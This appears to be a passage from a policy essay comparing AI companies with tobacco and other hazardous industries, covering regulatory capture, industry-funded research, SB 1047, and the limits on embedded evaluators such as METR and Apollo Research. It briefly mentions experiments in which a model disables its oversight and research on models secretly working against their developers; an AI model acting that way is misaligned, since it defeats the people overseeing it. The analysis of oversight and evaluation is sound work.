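*Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) describes how Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, fought all the way to the Supreme Court to stop the Food and Drug Administration from regulating cigarettes. In February 2000, a month before the court ruled in the industry's favour, the company announced that it was open to some regulation. Its private thinking had changed by 1999, when an internal presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unanswered scientific questions (*Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*).

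Philip Morris then spent years shaping the legislation. It helped write bills, and its chief lobbyist told congressional staff that the company would try to kill any bill that didn't give it the protection it wanted from damages in state lawsuits. It publicly criticized two early bills while privately rallying support for them, so that it wouldn't seem to be dictating terms to Congress.

Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. The law restricted marketing to young people, required graphic warning labels and gave the FDA power over what goes into cigarettes. But it barred the agency from banning cigarettes or removing all their nicotine, and it exempted menthol from a ban on flavourings. It also gave the industry three nonvoting seats on the committee that advises the FDA on tobacco.

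*Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argues that even a perfect law would have benefited Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and Philip Morris led the market. It had about half of the American market, while its nearest rival, Reynolds American, had 28 percent. Limits on advertising also hurt its competitors more, since smokers already knew its Marlboro brand.

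Rivals Reynolds and Lorillard objected to the law, which they thought would lock in Marlboro's market share and give it an unfair advantage, according to FEE, a free-market foundation. In public, Reynolds argued that the FDA was already overburdened, according to The Washington Times (2009). Alston & Bird's *Marc Scheineson Quoted by Dow Jones* (2009) quotes a lawyer who thought Philip Morris was betting it could survive whatever the FDA required and that "some of their weaker competitors cannot".

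That August, several companies sued to overturn the marketing rules. The FDA's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009) names six plaintiffs, including Reynolds and Lorillard. Philip Morris was not among them, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*.

Philip Morris's rivals had their own reasons to complain about the law it supported, and the law could have helped both the company and the public. Health advocates were divided over it. Still, the episode shows that a hazardous industry can support regulation as a business strategy. Good evidence of such a strategy includes internal plans, demands about particular clauses, and competitors who expect to lose. Critics of the AI companies have no comparable internal plans to cite. The bills that the companies have backed or opposed are a better guide to their motives than their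 warnings.

The timing also differs from that of the tobacco industry. Philip Morris came to support regulation after heavy defeats in court and a collapse in public opinion. Barker finds a similar pattern among nineteenth-century American railroads, which resisted federal regulation until they saw it coming and then worked to shape it. Amodei and Altman called AI a danger to humanity before anyone was threatening to regulate it. Regulatory capture might explain which rules their companies want now, but not why the two men started to worry.

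### Why sincerity isn't enough

In October 1997, Philip Morris conceded to a Senate committee that smoking is addictive "under some definitions". The statement was true, and *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* reports that after the 1998 settlement, the company's leaders came to see the admission as good for the company. An AI executive's warning could likewise be honest and correct and still benefit the company.

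Sincerity matters a great deal to the charge of deceit. When an appeals court upheld the racketeering ruling against the tobacco companies in May 2009, it stressed that they had known their statements were false and were not making "sincere attempts to persuade". An AI executive who fears extinction and says so isn't deceiving anyone about that fear. But an honest warning doesn't make it acceptable to keep creating the danger. Current Affairs makes this objection in the title *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI’s existential crisis*, argue more mildly that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that issue such warnings.

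Newport's dilemma leaves out an answer that many insiders give. A company might believe that AI could kill everyone and also that withdrawing would only leave the work to less careful rivals. Whether this justifies building AI depends on whether the rivals really are less careful and whether the company's presence speeds up the race. The argument is also suspiciously convenient, because every company can make it about the others, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop building.

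*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, an essay Newport wrote the day after Coxon resigned, makes a narrower proposal. Newport says the danger comes mainly from one kind of system, an AI agent with hacking tools and few safety checks that runs for days without supervision. He thinks the companies could stop developing such agents at almost no cost to their projected revenue, and suspects they continue because they hope to create a superintelligence. This suspicion is hard to reconcile with his other charge, that they spread fear to enrich shareholders. He gives no figures for the cost, which may be higher than he thinks, since customers presumably value agents that can do long tasks unsupervised.

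If a company keeps building AI only because its competitors do, it should welcome binding rules that slow everyone down, even if those rules would end its lead. Karpf puts little faith in voluntary slowdowns because he expects the executives to abandon any promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient. In 2023, some signatories ignored their own moratorium, which is some evidence for his view.

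## Influence over research and regulation

Critics who compare AI with tobacco say that AI companies use their influence over research and law to delay controls on their products, as tobacco companies did. Outsiders can check some of this because grants, campaign donations and positions on bills are often public, but a company's reasons for them are harder to find out.

### Technology companies' money in universities

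Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, argue that large technology companies fund universities in much the way that tobacco companies did. They list four things that tobacco companies wanted for their money:

- a reputation for social responsibility
- influence over universities' events and decisions
- influence over what individual scientists chose to study
- friendly academics who could speak for the industry

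Tobacco companies sometimes used crude pressure. After law students at the University of Toronto helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor, Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding from the law faculty's annual conference. The examples from technology companies are mostly milder. Several large companies sponsored the main machine-learning conference, and leaked documents showed that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

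Abdalla and Abdalla checked whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies. They then looked for any other financial tie, such as a company-funded PhD, an internship or consulting work.

| Professors whose funding was known | Direct funding from a technology company | Any financial tie |
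|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% (77 of 149) | 84% (125 of 148) |
| Those who had published on AI ethics | 58% (19 of 33) | 97% (32 of 33) |

The percentages leave out professors who hadn't published enough information about their funding, including 16 of the 49 who had written about AI ethics. The share of the 49 with a tie would be 65 percent if none of those 16 had one, and 98 percent if all of them did. So most of these professors had a tie, but it isn't certain that nearly all did.

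A "tie" could also be very slight. A professor who had interned at IBM for one summer decades earlier counted the same as one whose laboratory depended on Google's grants. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had once been an intern at Google, and he still compared it with a tobacco company.

Among all professors working on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding, also 58 percent, had received money directly from a technology company. One would expect this if the companies were simply paying for AI research, so the figures are not evidence that they were singling out people who might criticize them.

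To show bias, researchers would have to compare the conclusions of academics who took the money with those of academics who didn't. Researchers did something similar for tobacco, and found that symposiums on secondhand smoke were of poorer quality when the industry sponsored them. Abdalla and Abdalla don't attempt this for AI. They also don't claim that technology companies intend to distort research, since no lawsuit has produced documents like those that exposed the tobacco companies' intentions. They think academics who depend on an industry will drift towards its view of the problem whether or not anyone plans it. This is plausible, but their count only shows that companies had the opportunity to influence academics, and it ends in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

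AI companies may have more control over research than tobacco companies ever did. Anyone could buy a cigarette and test it, but a researcher who wants to study an unreleased AI model needs the company's permission. The companies also do much of the research themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2023.

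### Whether to wait for more evidence

Casper and colleagues focus mainly on calls for more evidence before governments regulate AI. They argue that industries used such calls to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run his company's delaying campaign. He later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

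One paper prints three quotations and invites readers to guess which are about AI. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill. The three sound alike, but the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared strategy, because asking for proof is reasonable unless the proof already exists, in which case it is evasive. By 1965 the Surgeon General had concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men, and there is no comparable finding about AI and extinction.

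Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors make the opposing case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), arguing that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. This position has considerable merit, because a government that restricts a technology over a danger that turns out not to exist gives up the benefits for nothing. Costly rules can also lead to regulatory capture.

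Casper and colleagues point out that five of the article's 17 authors had business interests that it did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. Bommasani and colleagues later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. The omission was a lapse in an article about policy, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Arvind Narayanan, who wasn't one of the five, has made much the same argument with Sayash Kapoor.

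Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how developers work, and often just require them to report on it, as nutrition labeling rules do for food companies. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules straight away, because those produce the missing evidence.

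They propose 15 goals of this kind. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government, assess the risks, get an independent assessment, and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, and courts could compare a company's safety paperwork with its competitors'. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals as of February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI.

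The emphasis on paperwork makes sense given the tobacco litigation, in which lawyers could prove what executives knew because the executives had written it down. Lawyers now advise companies to be careful about putting a product's dangers in writing, since a plaintiff might read it to a jury. An AI company could therefore avoid the tobacco companies' fate without being honest, by keeping few records. A legal duty to keep records would make that harder.

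The two groups agree more than the tobacco comparison implies. Bommasani and colleagues also favour a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, and they want policymakers to look into transparency requirements. They are less clear about whether governments should require companies to do any of this. They set milestones for researchers and policymakers, such as a taxonomy of risks, but Casper and colleagues object that nobody could tell when a milestone had been met, and that a government could therefore wait indefinitely.

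Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument when the rules are cheap. As they say, registering a model costs a developer very little. Paying for an independent assessment of every frontier model would cost much more, although they reply that the biggest developers have already promised to do risk assessments. Waiting for conclusive proof also makes less sense for extinction than for most hazards, because nobody would be left to act on the proof.

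### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill in that 2024 letter, would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. Many of these requirements were process rules, yet opponents attacked the bill for lack of evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and others wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

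OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should deal with such risks. Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and got several, including one that removed the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stopped just short of endorsing it.

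OpenAI's argument for federal rules is less convincing because Altman told the Senate a year later that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", though he might still have accepted a milder federal law.

Anthropic's behaviour can be interpreted in more than one way. Philip Morris also bargained over the clauses of a bill and then supported it. But a company can have honest opinions about rules it will have to follow, and if Anthropic had only wanted to avoid regulation, it could have joined its competitors in trying to defeat the bill.

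### Election money and bills in Congress

The companies and their backers also took different sides in the 2026 elections. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It started with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and, as an individual, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own super PACs. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress that supports AI safeguards.

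These were early commitments, not totals for the election, but Leading the Future started with at least five times what Anthropic gave. Heavy industry spending to prevent state regulation fits the tobacco comparison, but Anthropic's donation doesn't, unless the company expects to benefit from the rules.

Anthropic has also drafted a confidential AI bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the bill in October 2026. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators wouldn't have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would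 rewrite it.

This is probably the closest parallel so far to Philip Morris's work on the 2009 tobacco law. A leading company privately drafted the law that would govern it, and the draft made its products hard to block. The requirement to show an imminent risk is especially ill-suited to a danger that might give little warning. But Anthropic's reasons for wanting these clauses are unknown.

Amodei asked for tougher rules the next month. In a sequel to his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

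David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". That charge doesn't fit the waiting period very well, because the wait would mostly hold back companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. It fits the testing requirements better, if they also apply to small developers. Someone who shares Hubinger's fears might instead object that 90 days is too short to find and fix a serious problem. The bill that Anthropic lobbies for will be better evidence of what it wants than the leaked draft or the essay.

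### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

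Outside evaluation of AI models, if it works, would be very different from what tobacco companies did. Otherwise, it could resemble the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which let the industry look responsible without finding out much about its product. Whether it works depends largely on who pays the evaluators, what they can publish and what the company can remove from their reports.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for evaluations directly, even though it says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is also the largest business user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies have so much at stake in each other that it would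 probably affect some close calls.

Some nonprofit evaluators depend less on the companies but still have ties to them. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that the nonprofit has done no paid evaluations, holds no shares in AI developers and gives funders no editorial control. In 2025, 32 percent of its revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6 percent from donations by OpenAI employees. This money could make an evaluator gentler with the donors' employer. It could also have the opposite effect from tobacco money, if donors give out of fear of AI and favour evaluators who share that fear.

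METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has had six people working inside Anthropic since October. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. He adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This is a serious flaw in Amodei's comparison with bank supervision, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

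### What the evaluators can publish

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions, however, and it soon used a similar power on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster.

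METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the kind of evidence missing. Readers therefore know its conclusions but have to take many of its reasons on trust. Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that, with a few noted exceptions, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

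METR's work at Anthropic also allowed a rare comparison of an AI company's public and private statements. Anthropic said in its public report in August that AI had greatly sped up its research but had less than doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR had read a less certain private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

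Anthropic's public statement was a mild case of selective disclosure. It matched the company's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. METR published this comparison within about three months, whereas outsiders waited decades to make similar ones for tobacco.

OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of only six weeks.

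In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said the access OpenAI gave its assessors fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

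Another of Apollo's conditions, which may matter more, is that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also keep a true and damaging account from the public. Brown & Williamson, for example, would have been very unlikely to confirm what Jeffrey Wigand told CBS.

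Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors without being forced to, but thinks it has not kept Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

| | Tobacco's research committee | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mostly avoided whether smoking caused cancer | How much AI speeds up AI research, and the risks | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
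| What the company can keep out | Lawyers could refuse to fund unwelcome research | Non-public information | Confidential information, and staff accounts that nobody has confirmed |
| How readers find out | Through leaks and lawsuits, decades later | METR can disclose redactions | Apollo can explain the limits on its work |

AI evaluators are investigating the hazard itself and can tell the public when a company has withheld information. The tobacco industry did not allow its research committee to do either, so the new evaluation programmes differ substantially from the industry's approach.

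AI companies' evaluation programmes still have some of the weaknesses of the tobacco industry's research committee. The companies choose the evaluators and decide what they see, and they can cite the programme as proof of good behaviour whatever it finds. Abdalla and Abdalla describe a 1990 Mississippi trial at which jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the industry's research council had supported. AI companies could use a list of evaluators in the same way.

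Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge is weaker than the legal requirement that Casper and colleagues want. A law could specify what access evaluators get, pay them from a common fund and stop a company from dismissing them over an unwelcome report. It would also need to give someone the power to act on their findings, because an evaluator who finds that a model is dangerous can't stop the company from releasing it.

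## How the hazards differ, and what other industries show

Remedies that worked on tobacco will suit AI only if the two hazards are alike in the ways those remedies depend on. The hazards differ most in the evidence for each.

### Counting deaths and predicting them

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients from 20 London hospitals with 709 patients who didn't have cancer. Interviewers matched each lung cancer patient with a cancer-free patient of the same sex and similar age, usually in the same hospital, and asked both about their smoking.

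| | Lung cancer patients | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Men who had never smoked regularly | 2 of 649 (0.3%) | 27 of 649 (4.2%) |
| Women who had never smoked regularly | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | 32 of 60 (53.3%) |
| Male smokers who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |

Nearly all the men smoked, so the first row can look like a small difference. The usual way to compare such groups is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of being a smoker among the sick by the odds among everyone else:

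odds ratio = (647 × 27) / (2 × 622) ≈ 14

The figure of 14 is very rough because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, but chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large.

Doll and Hill also looked for other explanations for the result. The interviewers might have pressed harder about smoking when they thought a patient had lung cancer. But they had also interviewed 209 patients whom they wrongly believed to have it, and those patients' recorded habits matched those of other patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers' expectations hadn't produced the result. The disease couldn't have caused the smoking, because the smoking came first. Heavier smokers were also at greater risk. Inhaling seemed to make no difference, which didn't fit, but Doll and Hill reported it anyway and concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in causing lung cancer.

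In 1951 Doll and Hill began a stronger test by asking British doctors about their smoking and then recording their causes of death. According to *Mortality in relation to smoking*, about 69 percent of the men replied. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) reports on 34,439 of them, followed for up to 50 years. Each year lung cancer killed about 17 per 100,000 lifelong non-smokers. The rate was 131 per 100,000 among men who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 234 among those who smoked 15 to 24, and 415 among those who smoked 25 or more.

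Before the Surgeon General's report in 1964, other researchers had repeated both kinds of study many times. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a combined odds ratio of 5.4 for 25 studies of patients. It also reports that in seven studies like the one of doctors, smokers died of lung cancer at about 11 times the rate of non-smokers. Two studies by the American Tobacco Company had found no extra deaths among its workers, many of whom smoked heavily. The Surgeon General's committee dismissed them, partly because people with jobs are healthier than the general population to begin with.

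Nobody can study human extinction from AI this way, because it has never happened. The case that it could happen rests on arguments about what very capable systems would do, experiments with existing models, and expert judgment. The experiments are a little like painting tar on mice. They show that a model can, for example, disable its oversight under artificial conditions, but not how often this would happen outside the laboratory or how bad it would be.

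This difference in evidence weakens the tobacco comparison a good deal. A tobacco executive who denied in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer was contradicting dozens of studies of actual deaths, whereas an AI executive who calls extinction far-fetched is contradicting forecasts.

AI may be dangerous even before anyone has counted deaths from it. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, in 1986. Those nine successes were limited evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28 percent chance of disaster on every flight would still have a 1-in-20 chance of surviving all nine. AI's record is even less informative, because the systems that people fear most don't exist yet.

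### Smokers and everyone else

Cigarettes mostly kill the people who smoke them. Among the British doctors born between 1900 and 1930, about half of the cigarette smokers died from smoking, according to Cancer Research UK's *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004). Many smokers started young, became addicted and were misled about the risk, so smoking was not a fully free choice for them, and secondhand smoke also kills nonsmokers. Still, an adult who understood the danger could avoid most of it by not smoking.

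No one could avoid extinction by refusing to use AI or by living in a country that had banned it. This strengthens the case for regulating AI relative to tobacco. The usual objection to restricting cigarettes, that adults should be free to take risks with their own lives, has little force when the risk falls on everyone else.

Human extinction would kill the AI companies' staff too, whereas a cigarette executive could choose not to smoke. AI executives therefore have a personal reason to be careful, though it may not be a strong one. An executive who thinks a rival will build the same system anyway would not expect to be safer by stopping, and people take large risks with their lives for wealth and fame.

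### When waiting for proof makes sense

Much of the harm from smoking is reversible for people who quit in time. Cancer Research UK reports that stopping at 60 adds about three years to a smoker's life expectancy, and stopping at 30 adds about ten, roughly all the years they would have lost by continuing. Many of the doctors in the long study quit smoking, and lung cancer became relatively less common among them while other cancers did not. A government that acted on tobacco ten years late had allowed many deaths, but it could still prevent others among the remaining smokers.

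Suppose a hazard has a 5 percent chance of being real and, if real, would do $10 billion of damage a year. Precautions cost $1 billion a year, and three years of research will show whether the hazard is real. If the damage stops as soon as someone acts, waiting for the research costs an expected 0.05 × 10 × 3 = $1.5 billion, less than the $3 billion that three years of precautions would cost. But if a three-year delay locks in the damage for a century, waiting costs an expected 0.05 × 10 × 100 = $50 billion, and acting now is much cheaper, provided the precautions work.

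Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible damage, and irreversibility weakens the argument for waiting for proof. The benefits of AI strengthen that argument. If the precautions in the example meant giving up $20 billion a year, three years of them would cost $60 billion, and waiting would again be the better choice even though the damage is permanent. Cigarettes give smokers pleasure and governments tax revenue, but few people would say that civilization needs them. AI might speed up medicine and science, and if a cure is delayed, the deaths it would have prevented are also permanent.

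The result depends entirely on the 5 percent figure, which nobody can estimate reliably for AI. The example also leaves out that extinction is worse than any sum of money can sensibly express. It does show that large benefits are mainly an argument against broad and expensive precautions, such as a ban on all advanced AI, and a much weaker argument against a narrow ban on one especially dangerous kind of system.

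### Rivals that can't stop alone

If one tobacco company had closed in 1954, smokers would have switched brands, and the companies that stayed open would not have put any other company or country in danger. No government thought that it would lose a war by falling behind in cigarette production. AI companies and governments do worry about falling behind, and Trump opposes a slowdown for that reason.

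Rivalry makes it harder for anyone to slow down alone and makes national rules less effective. A country that taxed cigarettes and restricted smoking saved its own citizens' lives whatever its neighbours did, but one that halted risky AI development would still be exposed to the risk from development elsewhere. So the tobacco remedies, which were mostly national, probably aren't enough for AI, and agreements between companies or states matter more.

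### Industries that hid harm they could already see

Several other industries resemble tobacco more closely than AI does, because their own people learned of injuries that were already happening.

**Asbestos.** By 1935, doctors knew that asbestos dust scarred workers' lungs. That year the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an asbestos manufacturer, wrote to a lawyer at its rival Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and the lawyer agreed. In 1955 Richard Doll, of the London hospital study, found that long-serving workers at a British asbestos factory had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. The factory's owners tried to stop him from publishing. The American letters surfaced in lawsuits in the 1970s, and Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982.

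General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol made engines run smoothly. The compound went on sale as "Ethyl", a name that didn't mention lead. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey that made the compound, and the companies insisted the fuel was safe for the public. In 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, though it wanted further study. The industry then paid for most of that research for decades. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and the last country stopped selling it in 2021.

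**PFAS** are long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. In 1981 the manufacturer 3M told its customer DuPont that one of them had caused eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont then found defects in two of seven babies born to women who had worked with the chemical, and in 1984 it found the chemical in local tap water. It told neither the public nor the US environmental regulator. A lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying uncovered the documents around 2000. In 2012 a scientific panel concluded that the chemical was probably linked to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

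**Opioids.** Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996, and its sales staff told doctors it was less addictive than other opioids. In 2007 the company's parent firm and three executives pleaded guilty to charges over misleading marketing, and Purdue pleaded guilty to further federal crimes in 2020. Opioids killed more than 80,000 Americans in 2022, although most deaths involved illegally made fentanyl.

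These cases are the strongest support for the general suspicion behind the tobacco comparison, because companies in very different businesses found evidence of harm and kept quiet, played it down or sold the product as safe. They are useful for predicting how an AI company might respond if it learned that a chatbot it already sells was injuring users. They are less useful for extinction risk, because no AI company has records of people already harmed in that way that it could hide.

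### Exxon's forecasts

Exxon is a closer comparison to AI companies than the tobacco industry is, because its scientists predicted a harm that had barely begun. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every known projection the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers, and compared them with the warming that followed.

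Ten of the 16 projections, or 63 percent, matched the observed temperatures within the margin of uncertainty. But some of the 16 were only high and low versions of the same forecast, and when Supran and colleagues counted each graph or table once, ten of 12 matched, or 83 percent. On average the scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government researchers did.

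Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming the temperature would never change. The company's own models averaged 72 percent. The predictions that NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people lacked "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions", although the company's own scientists had been making reasonable predictions for two decades. Journalists uncovered the internal memos in 2015, and dozens of American cities, counties and states have since sued oil and gas companies. Two of the three researchers have given expert help in some of those cases, so they aren't disinterested, but anyone can check the projections against recorded temperatures.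 Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so Exxon let its scientists share some of their findings with other scientists while its executives gave the public a different account.

Climate change resembles AI extinction risk in several ways that smoking doesn't. Industry insiders forecast the harm, it affects people who never bought the product, fossil fuels bring enormous benefits, and no country can solve the problem alone. But Exxon's scientists could calculate the warming from well-understood physics, while nobody can calculate what a superintelligent machine would do. AI executives have also mostly been more alarming in public than Exxon's chief executive Lee Raymond ever was. A closer parallel to Exxon would be an AI company whose researchers estimated a serious chance of catastrophe while its chief executive told the public that nobody could know.

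### Nuclear power and accidents that haven't happened yet

Engineers had to estimate the chance of a nuclear reactor disaster before one had happened. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study that estimated the worst plausible accident would kill 3,400 people. A mid-1960s update for larger reactors found that an accident could be much worse, but the public did not see it until 1973. The commission, a government agency that promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, was mainly responsible for withholding the update.

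The next major study, in 1975, put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that this is a hundredfold range and that the estimate left out human error. The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, happened four years later, and human error played a large part in it.

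AI forecasters are in a worse position than those engineers, who at least knew how a reactor worked and could study how often valves and pumps failed. The comparison does support one remedy that David Robinson, who used to write OpenAI's safety reports, has asked for. Nuclear regulators act before anyone has died. They license plants in advance, put inspectors on site and can shut a reactor down.

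Nuclear power is also the usual example of too much caution. Critics say fear after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident ended American reactor building and left the country more dependent on coal, which kills far more people for the same amount of electricity. Hansen and Tickner reply that financial problems were a bigger cause. By September 1974, utilities had already delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors, and 14 months later they had delayed 122. These delays undercut the claim that one accident ended reactor building, but too much caution could still have contributed, because safety rules helped make reactors expensive.

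### The scientists who stopped

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments, and they apparently did. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The US government turned their approach into guidelines the next year.

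The feared outbreak never came, even after the government relaxed the guidelines within a few years. This suggests that the danger had always been small and that the precautions hadn't prevented a disaster. The pause also did little harm. By 1982, bacteria with a spliced human gene were producing insulin for diabetics.

AI insiders say they are warning the public about a danger they have inferred but not yet seen, and Asilomar is the best precedent for that. Unlike the AI insiders, however, the biologists also paused their work. They could do so because they were a small group who mostly knew one another, had no products on sale and risked little more than a few months' delay. An AI company that paused alone would risk losing its customers, its investors and its lead. Asilomar therefore shows that researchers can pause over a hypothetical hazard and resume later without much loss, but it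 is weak evidence that competing companies would do so without a law.

| Hazard | Basis of insiders' concern | Who bears the harm | Can it be undone? | What insiders told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Deaths among smokers | Mostly smokers | Partly, by quitting | Denial and doubt |
| Asbestos | Sick workers | Mostly workers | No, once people are ill | As little as possible |
| Leaded petrol | Poisoned workers | Anyone near traffic, especially children | Exposure can end, but brain damage lasts | That it was safe |
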